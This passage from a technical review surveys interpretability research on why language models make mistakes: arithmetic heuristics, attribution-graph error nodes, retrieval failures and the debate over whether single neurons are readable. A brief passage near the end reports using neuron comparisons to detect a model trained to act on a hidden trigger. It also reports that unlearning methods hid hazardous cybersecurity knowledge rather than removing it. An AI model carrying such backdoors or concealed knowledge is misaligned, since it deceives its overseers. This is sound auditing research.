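In one example, Llama had to evaluate (7*((5+9)+7)). It correctly added 5 and 9, but then multiplied 7 by 14 instead of adding 7 first. The classifier flagged this step, and an unusually high activation in a late layer was important to that prediction. The researchers traced the activation to a latent in the last layer that is associated with multiplication. When they set the latent to zero and let the model continue from just before the mistake, Llama wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the correct answer, 147.

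In the other, the expression was (-(5+(4*9))). Llama correctly calculated that 5+(4*9) equals 41, but then subtracted 41 from −1 and got −42. This time, the researchers suspected that a multiplication signal was missing. When they amplified a latent associated with multiplication, Llama multiplied 41 by −1 and got the correct answer, −41.

These experiments are better evidence of a cause than the classifier's scores, because they show that changing one latent would have changed the outcome. But the first latent is in the last layer, where it can affect the output almost directly. Suppressing it may simply have made the model less likely to write "Multiply", leaving "Add" as the next most likely word. Forbidding the word "Multiply" at that point without changing any latents would test this. If Llama still wrote the correct step, the intervention would have revealed little about its reasoning.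 The intervention also doesn't show why the latent was active too early, which is the mistake that needs explaining.

It is also unclear how far the results generalise. Correcting one mistake required less multiplication and correcting the other required more, and the researchers knew the right answer when they chose each change. They don't report how many other latents or problems they tried, or whether the same changes would spoil steps that Llama gets right. They reasonably describe the work as a proof of concept, but they also write that it shows the graph's "structural signatures are causally implicated in errors". The interventions changed single latents, so they do not show that density, centrality or any other aspect of the graph's shape causes mistakes. A stronger test would decide in advance on a rule for choosing the latent, apply it to every flagged step in a new set of problems,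 and count how many answers it corrects and how many it spoils.

### When the evidence is in the prompt but the answer is wrong

In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches for relevant documents and adds them to the model's prompt. The model can still answer wrongly when the documents contain the answer. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares the attribution graphs of such failures with those of correct answers. The study used three sets of questions that require combining several passages, and took 500 correct and 500 wrong answers by Llama 3 8B Instruct from each set.

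Their graphs show less detail than those of Zhao and colleagues. Like Zhao and colleagues, they start with transcoder latents, but they then add up the contributions of all the latents at each token. A node therefore stands for a token's whole representation at one layer and has no label, as in the Qwen3 graphs of Tan and colleagues. Their definition of the graph also mentions no error nodes, so the graph doesn't show when the transcoders miss part of the computation.

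Guo and colleagues calculated six numbers for each graph. The graphs of correct answers had longer paths, more edges per node, higher density and fewer groups of three unconnected nodes than those of wrong answers. They also had more groups in which two nodes influence the same third node, and less concentration of influence on a single node. The researchers interpret long paths as deeper reasoning, but longer answers can also have longer paths because they contain more tokens. The study used equal numbers of correct and wrong answers but did not match them by length.

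A neural network trained on these graphs was about 11.5 percentage points more accurate, on average, at recognising correct answers than Llama was when asked whether its own answer was right. The network wasn't compared with any other method, so it's hard to say how much the graphs contributed.

Guo and colleagues then looked at 667 questions whose documents included both useful and distracting passages. When Llama answered wrongly, less influence passed between the words of the question, and more passed from the question to parts of the answer that matched the documents. They interpret this as the model relying on passages that resemble the question before it has worked out what the question means.

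To test this, they changed Llama's attention while it answered. In the early layers, they multiplied attention between words of the question by 1.5 and attention to the documents by 0.5. In the later layers, they also multiplied attention between the question and the generated answer by 1.5. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, a net gain of about 34 correct answers.

This is better evidence of a general cause than the two arithmetic cases, because the researchers applied the same change to every question. But they seem to have used the same 667 questions to develop and test the idea. They also changed three kinds of attention together, so any one of them could be responsible for the gain. Over 38% of answers were still wrong, and the average doesn't show which of the original failures were due to the pattern they identified.

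### What a high share of error nodes could mean

Neither study tests whether error nodes are a useful warning by themselves. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CodeCircuit*, propose a measure for this in code written by Gemma 2 2B, with one graph per line of code:

η = total weight of edges from error nodes / total weight of edges from latents

η uses the absolute values of the edge weights. If the edges from error nodes add up to 30 and those from latents add up to 60, η is 30/60, or 0.5. He et al. interpret a high η as a sign that the model relies on "opaque heuristics" and is more likely to make a logical mistake.

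A high η can have other causes, because η depends on the transcoder as well as on Gemma. A more accurate transcoder would probably lower η without changing how Gemma computes the same code. A high η may therefore only mean that the transcoder lacks a latent for something Gemma represents well.

The input may also be unusual. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* notes that error nodes often have more influence on complex or rare inputs. The scrambled request that Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly refused is an example. Unusual inputs can lead to more mistakes, so η could predict failures even if the untraced computation worked correctly.

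The remaining possibility is that the computation has broken down and produced activations unlike those the transcoder was trained on. Researchers could distinguish this from the other explanations by comparing correct and wrong answers to equally unusual prompts, using several transcoders. If a missing latent is responsible, η should fall with a transcoder that has learned it. If the input is merely unusual, η should be about as high for correct answers as for wrong ones. If the computation has broken down, η should be higher for wrong answers with every transcoder, and replacing the error vectors with those from a similar, successful run should correct some of the mistakes.

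A low value for the error nodes would not rule out a mistake either. In the two arithmetic cases, the researchers corrected the answer by changing a latent they could label, so a warning based only on error nodes might have missed both mistakes.

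## Arithmetic errors that come from many small rules

Zhao and colleagues corrected two arithmetic errors by changing a single latent in each case. Many other wrong sums may have no such latent, because language models seem to do arithmetic by combining many approximate rules. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) call this a "bag of heuristics" in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. If they are right, a wrong sum can be explained even when its cause is spread across many rules, since researchers can measure what each rule contributes to each possible answer and add up the contributions.

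### Finding the neurons that produce the answer

Nikankin and colleagues studied Llama 3 8B and 70B and two older open models, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J. They describe Llama 3 8B in most detail. The prompts were bare problems such as "226 - 68 =", with numbers up to 300 and one of the four basic operators. Every number was a single token, so the model had to produce the whole answer in one step. To find the circuit, they used only problems that the model solved correctly.

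They replaced one component's activation with its activation on another problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured the effect as

E = ½ · [(P\*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P\*(r)) / P\*(r)]

where r is the answer to the original problem, r′ is the answer to the other one, and P and P\* are the probabilities before and after the replacement. Suppose the replacement halves the probability of r from 0.8 to 0.4 and triples that of r′ from 0.01 to 0.03. The two terms are then 2 and 1, and E is 1.5.

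A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last token position, where the MLP layers from layer 16 onwards compute the answer. About 200 neurons in each of these layers (1.5% of the layer's neurons) were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance. The analysis used the model's own neurons instead of a dictionary, so there was no reconstruction error.

The faithfulness score is based on the correct answer's logit divided by the largest logit. If a circuit gives the correct answer a logit of 19 and a wrong one a logit of 20, this ratio is 0.95, but the circuit still answers wrongly. A circuit can therefore score well without capturing the small differences that separate right answers from wrong ones.

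### What the neurons respond to

Each neuron multiplies a fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream. The researchers plotted each neuron's activation for every pair of numbers, then used the unembedding matrix to see which answers the neuron's vector promotes. For example, one neuron in layer 24 is strongly active on subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of numbers in that range.

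Most of the important neurons fit one or more of these rules:

| Kind of rule | Example of when the neuron is active |
|---|---|
| Range | The result is between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | The first number leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5 |
| Digit pattern | The result ends in 64 |
| Identical numbers | Both numbers in the problem are the same |
| Several results (division only) | The result is 4, 5 or 7 |

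Rules that depend on both numbers tend to promote matching answers directly, while rules that depend on only one often write information that later layers use.

To label a neuron automatically, the researchers counted the problems that fit a rule, took the same number of problems on which the neuron was most active, and compared the two lists. For rules that promote answers directly, they also considered how much the neuron raised the correct answer. They gave the neuron the label if the lists overlapped by at least 60%. By this standard, 91% of the important neurons implemented at least one rule, but a neuron could miss up to 40% of the problems its label covers.

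### How a sum can come out wrong

The numbers in this example are invented. A model has to add 47 and 38, and its rules add the following amounts to the logits of three possible answers:

| Rule | 75 | 84 | 85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The result ends in 5 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| The result is between 80 and 89 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| The result is between 82 and 95 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Four rules that favour 70 to 79 when adding a number in the forties to one in the thirties | 3 | 0 | 0 |
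| Total | 7 | 3.5 | 7.5 |

The last four rules contribute 0.75 each. They work for 41 + 32 but are misleading when the last digits add up to 10 or more. The correct answer, 85, still scores 0.5 higher than any other, although no rule supports only that answer.

Now suppose the rule for 80 to 89 responds weakly to this pair of numbers and adds only 0.5. The total for 85 falls to 6, and the model answers 75. Removing any one rule would leave the answer wrong. For instance, without one of the four misleading rules, the total for 75 would still be 6.25, which is more than 6.

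The model would answer correctly if we removed two of the misleading rules, restored the weak rule to full strength, or increased the contribution of the rule for 82 to 95 by more than 1. Calling any one of these rules the cause would be somewhat arbitrary. But someone who knew all the contributions could predict the answer of 75 and work out which changes would correct it.

### Removing rules from the model

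To test whether the rules matter, Nikankin and colleagues took one rule at a time and set all its neurons to zero. Accuracy started at 95%. It fell by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that fit the rule and by less on other problems. The model could still solve many of the matching problems because other rules also supported the right answer. Some neurons were also inactive on problems that their rule should cover, so setting them to zero made no difference there.

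In a second experiment, the researchers removed neurons belonging to several of the rules that fit a given problem at once. Accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number of neurons from other rules. So the rules produce the answer together, even when no single rule is necessary.

They repeated this experiment on versions of Pythia saved at different stages of training, to check whether the model had relied on another method earlier. Removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage they tested.

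### When later parts compensate

So far, the remaining rules have contributed the same amounts as before. In real models, removing one part can also change what later parts do. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, illustrate this with a small model in which the output is

y = x + f(x, u)

Here u is the input, x is a component that normally equals u, and f is a later component. The output can stay the same when a researcher sets x to zero, for two different reasons:

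erasure: f = −x, so y is always 0

self-repair: f = 0 as long as x = u, and f = u otherwise, so y is always u

If u is 5, the output under erasure is 0 with or without x, because f cancels whatever x contributes. Under self-repair, x normally supplies the whole output of 5, and f supplies it only once x is gone. Removing x and measuring only the output would show no effect in either case. Measuring f before removing x would distinguish them, because f is −5 under erasure and 0 under self-repair.

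In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found self-repair, in which later parts of a model compensate for a removed part, across model families and sizes, but it was imperfect and noisy. Suppose a rule adds 2 to the logit of the correct answer, which leads by 1. A researcher removes the rule, and later parts make up for 70% of the loss, as backup attention heads did in the study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite. The lead shrinks by only 0.6, so the answer stays correct. Without compensation, the lead would have shrunk by 2 and the answer would have become wrong.

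Self-repair would also make a wrong sum harder to explain. The contributions measured in the intact model would still add up to its answer but would no longer predict the effect of removing a rule. Nikankin and colleagues measured accuracy in their removal experiments, but accuracy can't show whether the other rules stayed the same. Comparing the drop in the correct answer's logit with the removed neurons' contribution would reveal any compensation.

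### What is known about real wrong answers

Llama 3 8B solved 97% of the additions, 96% of the subtractions, 92% of the divisions and 84% of the multiplications. Nikankin and colleagues considered whether the mistakes happen because too few rules apply to some problems or because the rules that apply give the correct answer too little support. They compared 50 problems that the model solved with 50 that it got wrong.

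The evidence did not support the first explanation, because the problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than the ones it got right. To test the second, the researchers added up how much the rules' neurons contributed to the correct answer's logit. This total was slightly higher on average for the problems the model got right, and the researchers conclude that weak support for the correct answer is the main reason for the mistakes.

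A slight average difference does not justify so strong a conclusion. The total also leaves out the support for the model's wrong answer. In the invented example, 75 already gets 4 for ending in 5, so if the misleading rules added more than 3.5, it would beat 85 even with 85 at its full total of 7.5. A better test would compare the contributions to both answers on each problem, use them to predict the model's specific mistake, and then change a few rules to see whether the answer becomes correct. It would be especially useful for Pythia and GPT-J, which solved only 30% and 23% of the additions.

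The many-rules account therefore explains how the model reaches its answers better than it explains particular errors. It does show how an error could arise without any one faulty part. The graphs for Qwen3's unexplained MATH mistakes could not show this because their nodes had no labels.

### Correcting an answer with neurons from another format

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, changed the neurons on problems that a model had answered wrongly. They gave three Llama 3 models, with about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, the same calculations as bare arithmetic, Python code and short word problems. On multiplication, the largest model solved 97% of the problems written as code, but only 75% of those written as bare arithmetic and 65% of the word problems.

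For each format, the researchers ranked neurons by their effect on the answer, then selected those that ranked highly in all three. Removing these shared neurons reduced performance far more than removing the same number of random ones. The model kept nearly all of its performance when the researchers replaced the other neurons in the later MLP layers with averages, as long as attention and the earlier layers remained intact.

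Naganna and colleagues then looked for calculations that the model got right in one format and wrong in another. They copied the activations of the shared neurons at the last token from the successful run into the failed one. With about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected more than 97% of the mistakes in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85% in multiplication. Copying random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the failures come from different activity in the same neurons rather than from a different circuit for each format.

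However, the successful run had already computed the right answer by the time it reached the copied layers, so copying its neuron values may simply have transferred that answer to the failed run. The experiment shows that the failed run could still produce the right answer if these neurons had the right values. It remains unclear why their values were wrong. The cause may lie in attention or earlier layers, which the researchers did not study.

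The neurons' labels were less consistent than their effects. On average, 31% of the shared neurons in the largest model had exactly the same kinds of rule in all three formats, although the labels usually overlapped. A rule found with bare arithmetic may therefore describe only part of what a neuron responds to elsewhere.

### Parallel paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Ameisen and colleagues found similar rules when they examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes "calc: 36+59=", using the latents of a cross-layer transcoder instead of neurons. One path estimates the size of the sum, and on it latents for numbers near 30 and near 59 lead to a latent for sums near 92. Another path works out the last digit, and on it latents for numbers ending in 6 and 9 lead to latents for sums ending in 5. Together, the two paths activate a latent for sums ending in 95, which supports the correct answer.

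Between the latents for the two numbers and those for the sum are what Ameisen and colleagues call lookup-table latents. One of them is active when the first number ends in 6 and the second in 9. The model needs some such intermediate step because of how a latent or neuron adds up its inputs. Suppose a latent receives p(a) from the first number and q(b) from the second, and is active when p(a) + q(b) exceeds a threshold. For any choice of p and q,

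[p(1) + q(4)] + [p(2) + q(3)] = [p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)]

If the latent is active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side exceeds twice the threshold. At least one bracket on the right must exceed the threshold, so the latent is also active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. It can't respond to every pair that adds up to 5 without also responding to some that don't. A later latent can respond to exactly the pairs that add up to 5 by combining several lookup-table latents.

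To test the paths, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of some latents. Reversing the latents for a number ending in 6 made the last-digit path much weaker but left the estimate of size mostly intact, and Haiku answered 98 with high confidence. This answer seems to combine the right tens digit with the last digit of 9 + 9. But reversing the latents for a number ending in 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected by the same reasoning, and the researchers warn against reading too much into the exact digits.

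Reversing the lookup-table latents for 6 and 9 spread Haiku's predictions over a range of about 5, and reversing the latent for sums ending in 95 spread them more widely. These experiments caused errors in a model that had been right, so they show how a sum could go wrong if one path failed. Nobody has shown that Haiku's ordinary mistakes arise this way.

### Why addition can be checked completely

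There are only 10,000 ways to add two numbers from 0 to 99, so Ameisen and colleagues could plot a latent's activity on all of them. Such a plot describes the latent completely for prompts of this form. The plots revealed mistakes in labels the researchers had given latents after reading ordinary text. For example, they had thought the latent for 6 plus 9 was for sums ending in 5, because of the text that came after the places where it was active.

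Confusing these two latents could mislead someone investigating a wrong sum. If they took the latent for 6 plus 9 to be the one for sums ending in 5, they would expect it to be active on 7 + 8 and could mistake its normal inactivity there for a failure to recognise the last digit. The researchers also had trouble telling apart latents for approximate sums at different scales, and they suggest that labels for subjects such as refusal must be much less precise.

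Addition is easy to check because researchers can list every problem, know every correct answer and state exactly when a rule applies. There is no such list of all requests to write a travel plan without commas, or of all scrambled requests for malware. For these behaviours, researchers have to judge a latent from a sample of texts, and a cause may depend on texts outside the sample.

Even in arithmetic, the full check covers only what the latents respond to. It doesn't remove the transcoder's errors or show that the model would use the same latents midway through a long calculation. The MATH problem in which Qwen3-0.6B had to choose a digit after 1.4 is closer to that situation, because the digit depended on a power and on text the model had already written.

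### Separate rules or a digit-by-digit method

Some researchers doubt that the rules are as unconnected as the word "bag" suggests. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds. They gave Llama 3 8B additions without carrying, such as 347 + 231 = 578, then replaced the activations of the units group with those from 261 + 512 = 773. If the groups work independently, the answer should change to 573, with only the last digit coming from the second problem.

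With the best selection threshold for each group, this kind of swap produced the expected answer in 51% of cases for the units digit, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. With Llama 3 70B, the shares were 24%, 15% and 33.5%. The groups clearly influence particular digits, but they often don't determine them, especially in the larger model.

Together, these groups also include about 60% of the MLP neurons in an average layer of Llama 3 8B, compared with 1.5% for the circuit of Nikankin and colleagues. The difference arises at least partly because Baeumel and colleagues chose neurons whose activity distinguishes one digit calculation from another, whereas Nikankin and colleagues chose those with the largest effect on the answer.

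Baeumel and colleagues suggest that many of the apparently separate rules are parts of digit calculations. For example, a neuron for results between 900 and 999 is also a neuron for a 9 in the hundreds place, and a neuron for even results depends only on the last digit. They found both kinds of neurons in the expected groups, though they checked only a small selection by eye. The two accounts are compatible if each digit's calculation consists of many rules.

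The carry seems to come from parts of the model outside the units group. The researchers also copied the units group from a problem that needed a carry into one that did not. In Llama 3 8B, this raised the probability of the answer that changed only the last digit much more than the probability of the answer that also added 1 to the tens. If the parts that handle the carry failed, the answer would be too small by exactly 10, as with 75 for 47 + 38. Counting how often real mistakes differ from the right answer by 10 or 100 would show whether this is a common cause.

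Another account starts from how models represent numbers. As Ameisen and colleagues describe it, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found parts of the activations that track a number's size and its remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. A model could calculate each remainder separately, like a clock hand moving around a dial, and then combine the results. The paths in Haiku look broadly similar, but this account does not cover Haiku's latents for numbers that start with particular digits, such as 95.

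The evidence from larger models is mixed. Nikankin and colleagues found that removing matching rules had a stronger effect in the two Llama models than in Pythia and GPT-J, but Baeumel and colleagues' digit swaps worked less well in Llama 3 70B than in the 8B model. How a model divides numbers into tokens also matters. Gemma 2 9B writes numbers one digit at a time. When it was about to write the first digit of a three-digit answer, Baeumel and colleagues found many neurons for the hundreds digit, fewer for the tens and none for the units.

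In all of these experiments, the model had to answer without writing out any steps. A reasoning model can add the digits one column at a time and write down each carry, so it may need its approximate rules only for very small sums. Its mistakes could then come from miscopying a digit or skipping a step, which would not show up in a list of addition rules.

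## The claim that single neurons were readable all along

The arithmetic studies found readable rules in a model's own neurons without training a dictionary. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argues in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026) that researchers can read most neurons in language models, even very large ones. He calls this a working hypothesis.

If he is right, researchers may not have found the causes of some failures because they have been looking at the wrong unit. A dictionary approximates what an MLP layer does and leaves an error. The contributions of the layer's own neurons add up exactly to its output, so a trace through neurons would have no error nodes there.

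### The cat-and-car neuron

The best-known polysemantic neuron belongs to InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, and responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers, including Cammarata, took it as evidence that networks put unrelated things in the same neuron. After looking at the images again, Cammarata decided that it detects V shapes. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes push its activation in the opposite direction. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it responds to pool tables but not to a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

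The shapes that don't activate the neuron are important evidence, because anyone who looks long enough can find something in common between almost any two pictures. The V-shape label also rules out some shapes, so new images could prove it wrong.

Cammarata attributes most apparent polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron branches out from one thing to related things. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its first and last uses were unrelated. Under superposition, by contrast, two things can share a neuron merely because they rarely occur together, so knowing one use doesn't help predict the other.

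He also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but he says 99 to 100% are in the new version. Smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car where a larger version had several neurons. This is good evidence that superposition wasn't what made InceptionV1's neurons hard to interpret. It is weaker evidence about language models, which have to represent far more than the 1,000 categories that InceptionV1 sorts images into.

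### What the new figures count

For language models, Cammarata counts neuron poles. The post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), by inneratom-ai, defines a pole as one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. Many recent models have neurons of the form

a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

where x is the input to the MLP layer, and g and u are learned directions. SiLU is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. The neuron then adds a·w to the residual stream, where w is a fixed vector. If g·x is 2 and u·x is −3, the activation is about −5.3, so the neuron pushes the stream in the direction opposite to w. A positive activation would push it along w, and the two signs can have different uses.

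| Model and year | What researchers examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | 307,200 neurons | 1.7% interpretable by the most generous measure |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Random sample of 500 neurons | About 70% with one main meaning |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron poles, in a preliminary audit | About 90% with one main job, about 7% with two related jobs, 2–4% not yet understood |

The 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable, as the blogger thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything*. They come from different models, and one is a share of neurons while the other is a share of poles. A neuron with two unrelated functions, one for each sign, could count as two poles with one function each.

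The standard also changed. In the 2023 project, which Cammarata started at OpenAI, GPT-4 wrote a description of each neuron, and the score depended on how well GPT-4 could predict the neuron's activity from that description. A neuron with one clear meaning would score poorly if GPT-4 described it badly. The new audits instead assess how many meanings a neuron has. Going back to GPT-2 XL removes the difference between models, but not the differences in tools and standards. With 500 neurons, sampling error is only about 4 percentage points either way, so the 70% figure depends much more on what counts as one meaning.

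Cammarata acknowledges this. The share depends on how weak the activations included in an audit are. When weakly active, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds to other voyages and to steam engines. Tool errors can also lower the share. The tool looked only at the preceding text, so it missed that some of this neuron's apparently unrelated uses came just before the word "boat". From small samples of strong activations, he estimates that about 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures. That is an easier standard than having one main job, since a neuron with three related jobs would meet it.

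### The technical paper

On 10 November, Goodfire published the technical paper that the essay had promised. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studies a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so its results do not directly check the 90% figure for Qwen3-32B. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture of experts, meaning each layer has many small MLPs and a router that sends each token to a few of them.

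The researchers first tested how many neurons matter at once. For each token, they kept the strongest 7.8% of activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Next they traced which parts of the model drive a neuron and which parts use its output in different contexts, and grouped the results into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. The researchers concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, such as a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes.

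AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons, which the researchers tested in three ways. A judge model given a description could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When a neuron was removed, filling in its strong activations with values predicted from its description repaired 73% of the damage that this method could repair at best. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token collection.

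These are good results for general descriptions, but the descriptions could still miss the cause of a failure. Random text is an easy comparison, because most of it has nothing to do with the neuron. A harder test would use text that resembles the neuron's subject but doesn't activate the neuron. The 73% figure also covers only strong activations, where descriptions work best.

The 2.9% rise in loss is an average over ordinary text. Like a dictionary's reconstruction error, the dropped activations can matter little on average but still determine the answer on a particular prompt. An analysis that drops weak activations therefore leaves something out, even though the full set of neurons does not. Its advantage over a dictionary is that a researcher can go back and examine the dropped neurons.

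Inneratom-ai repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models, adjusting how many neurons each one kept until its loss rose by 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons. Goodfire's figure of 7.8% leaves out the neurons in an expert that processes every token. Inneratom-ai calculates that with those neurons included, the model Goodfire tested keeps about 18% of its active neurons, though 12% would be enough if the kept neurons were chosen from all the active ones.

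For comparison, the largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku used about 235 latents per token. The models differ, and tracing one output doesn't require all 286,000 neurons. Still, the transcoder's account is much shorter than the neurons' but, unlike theirs, has gaps.

### Objections and replies

Neel Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", IBTimes UK reports. He thinks the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. He also doubts that labels can guarantee a complete picture. In an example Hindustan Times describes, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when active together with a neuron for socks.

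This second objection holds even if every label is correct. A label describes what one neuron usually does, but a failure may come from an unusual combination of neurons. In the invented example of adding 47 and 38, every rule had a clear label, but someone had to add up all the rules' contributions to see why the model would answer 75.

Other researchers were more dismissive. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings is understood. Some of the strongest praise came from OpenAI employees, one of whom expected people to remember the essay as "a major moment in scientific history". The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's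 Eye* reports that OpenAI had been in talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership.

Cammarata wrote a follow-up after the online debate and co-wrote the technical paper, which makes a weaker claim than the essay did. The paper claims that a neuron's important activations have a few functions that a short description can capture, not that every neuron means one thing.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, offer a stricter definition of a mixed neuron that considers what the neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the writer of the Gospel of John. In both cases it promotes the token "John". The neuron's automatic description doesn't mention the name.

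They found that neurons add two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This partly answers Nanda's first objection, but a neuron could pass their test and still add one concept in one context and an unrelated one in another.

### Failures traced through neurons

Nobody appears to have published a case in which researchers used neurons to trace a failure that dictionaries had been unable to explain. To demonstrate such a case, researchers would need a wrong answer whose attribution graph leads mostly to error nodes. They would then have to find the responsible neurons, change them to correct the answer, and get the same result on new prompts.

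The closest evidence comes from the second half of the same project, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), in which Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with its counterpart in the original. When researchers had deliberately trained a model to misbehave, for instance by responding to a hidden trigger, the comparison helped an auditor find the behaviour. Shone and Dunlap also examined models trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the training methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and neurons helped to show how.

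Here neurons do help to explain unwanted behaviour. But the method requires a copy of the model from before the behaviour appeared, and no such copy exists for an ordinary arithmetic error or failure to follow an instruction. On the more familiar task of detecting harmful text, neurons did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Sparse autoencoders had similarly done worse than trained probes.

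The cause of a failure may also be spread across many neurons, even if each one is readable. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented something related to the fact. A researcher could then say what each neuron contributes without finding one that decides the answer. Naganna and colleagues corrected wrong calculations by changing neurons, but did not find out why those neurons' values were wrong.

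Neurons would help most in cases like Haiku's correct refusal of the scrambled request, where the missing steps were in the MLP layers. They would help less with the multiple-choice question about the Second World War, where attention selected the answer. Goodfire's own chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, does not expect neurons to be enough. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, he says MLP layers are already fairly easy to study, and predicts that researchers will use a set of tools, including a different method, parameter decomposition, for attention.

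### Circuits of neurons and changes to the weights

Interest in neurons had revived before the essay. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE latents do. They use gradients to find the neurons that matter for an output. On subject–verb agreement, about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice of verb, whereas Marks and colleagues had needed about 50,000 to explain half of the behaviour. The methods differ, so the gap doesn't measure progress directly, but it suggests the earlier count made neurons look worse than they are. The main doubt is whether a small circuit that can control an output also accounts for how the model normally produces it.

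Parameter decomposition changes the unit more radically by dividing up the model's weights instead of its activations. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, look for components that add up to the original weights:

θ = θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₙ

Training favours simple components and the use of as few as possible on each input. Unlike a neuron, a component can cover part of an attention layer or extend over several layers. The method recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks, including one with features in superposition. This is its best early result, but it leaves room for doubt because language models, unlike toy networks, have no known answer to check against.

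A third approach is to train a model that is easier to analyze. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by forcing most weights to be zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. They then removed every part a given task didn't need. One of the resulting circuits closes a Python string with the matching quotation mark, and it is small enough to follow from start to finish. One part detects the opening mark and its type, and attention copies the type to the end of the string. But sparse models are less capable for their size, and the researchers had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A circuit in a sparse model also doesn't explain a failure in an ordinary one unless both work the same way.

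Jacob Drori replicated the main results and argues in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* that pruned circuits can work differently from the full sparse model. Pruning found circuits that performed well even on a nonsense task, and a pruned circuit could lack attention patterns that were important in the full model. Pruning searches for parts that can do the task when the activations of all other parts are replaced with their averages, and those parts may do something different when the rest of the model is running.

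## When an account of a failure explains it and when it only describes it

Most work on unexplained failures falls between explaining them and describing them. It has produced, for example, a change that works on one prompt or a prediction without a known cause. The table compares the eight cases. In the fourth column, "undecoded" means that part of the cause is activity nobody has interpreted, "distributed" means that the cause is spread across many parts, and "miscut" means that the dictionary divided the cause misleadingly.

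| Case | Located | Left over | Why | Intervention that worked | What could be predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 (no failure studied) | Linear part of the error, about half of it | Content of the nonlinear part | Undecoded | Adding back either part restored some performance | Size of the error on each token |
| Verb agreement in Gemma 2 2B (usually correct) | Latents for singular and plural subjects | Content of the error nodes | Undecoded | Swapping error nodes between paired prompts shifted the verb | Gemma's preference on about half of the clear-cut prompts |
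| Scrambled request to Claude 3.5 Haiku (correct refusal) | Refusal latents | How Haiku recognised the request | Undecoded | None reported | Nothing |
| First letter of "short" in Gemma 2 2B (correct) | Latent for "short" | Small effects of other latents | Miscut | Setting the latent to zero sharply reduced support for S | Which dictionaries have more such gaps |
| Benchmark mistakes by Qwen3 (wrong) | Influential prompt words, for most instruction failures | Reasons for 11 of 16 MATH mistakes | Not known | Masking one or two tokens displaced the wrong token | Not tested on new prompts |
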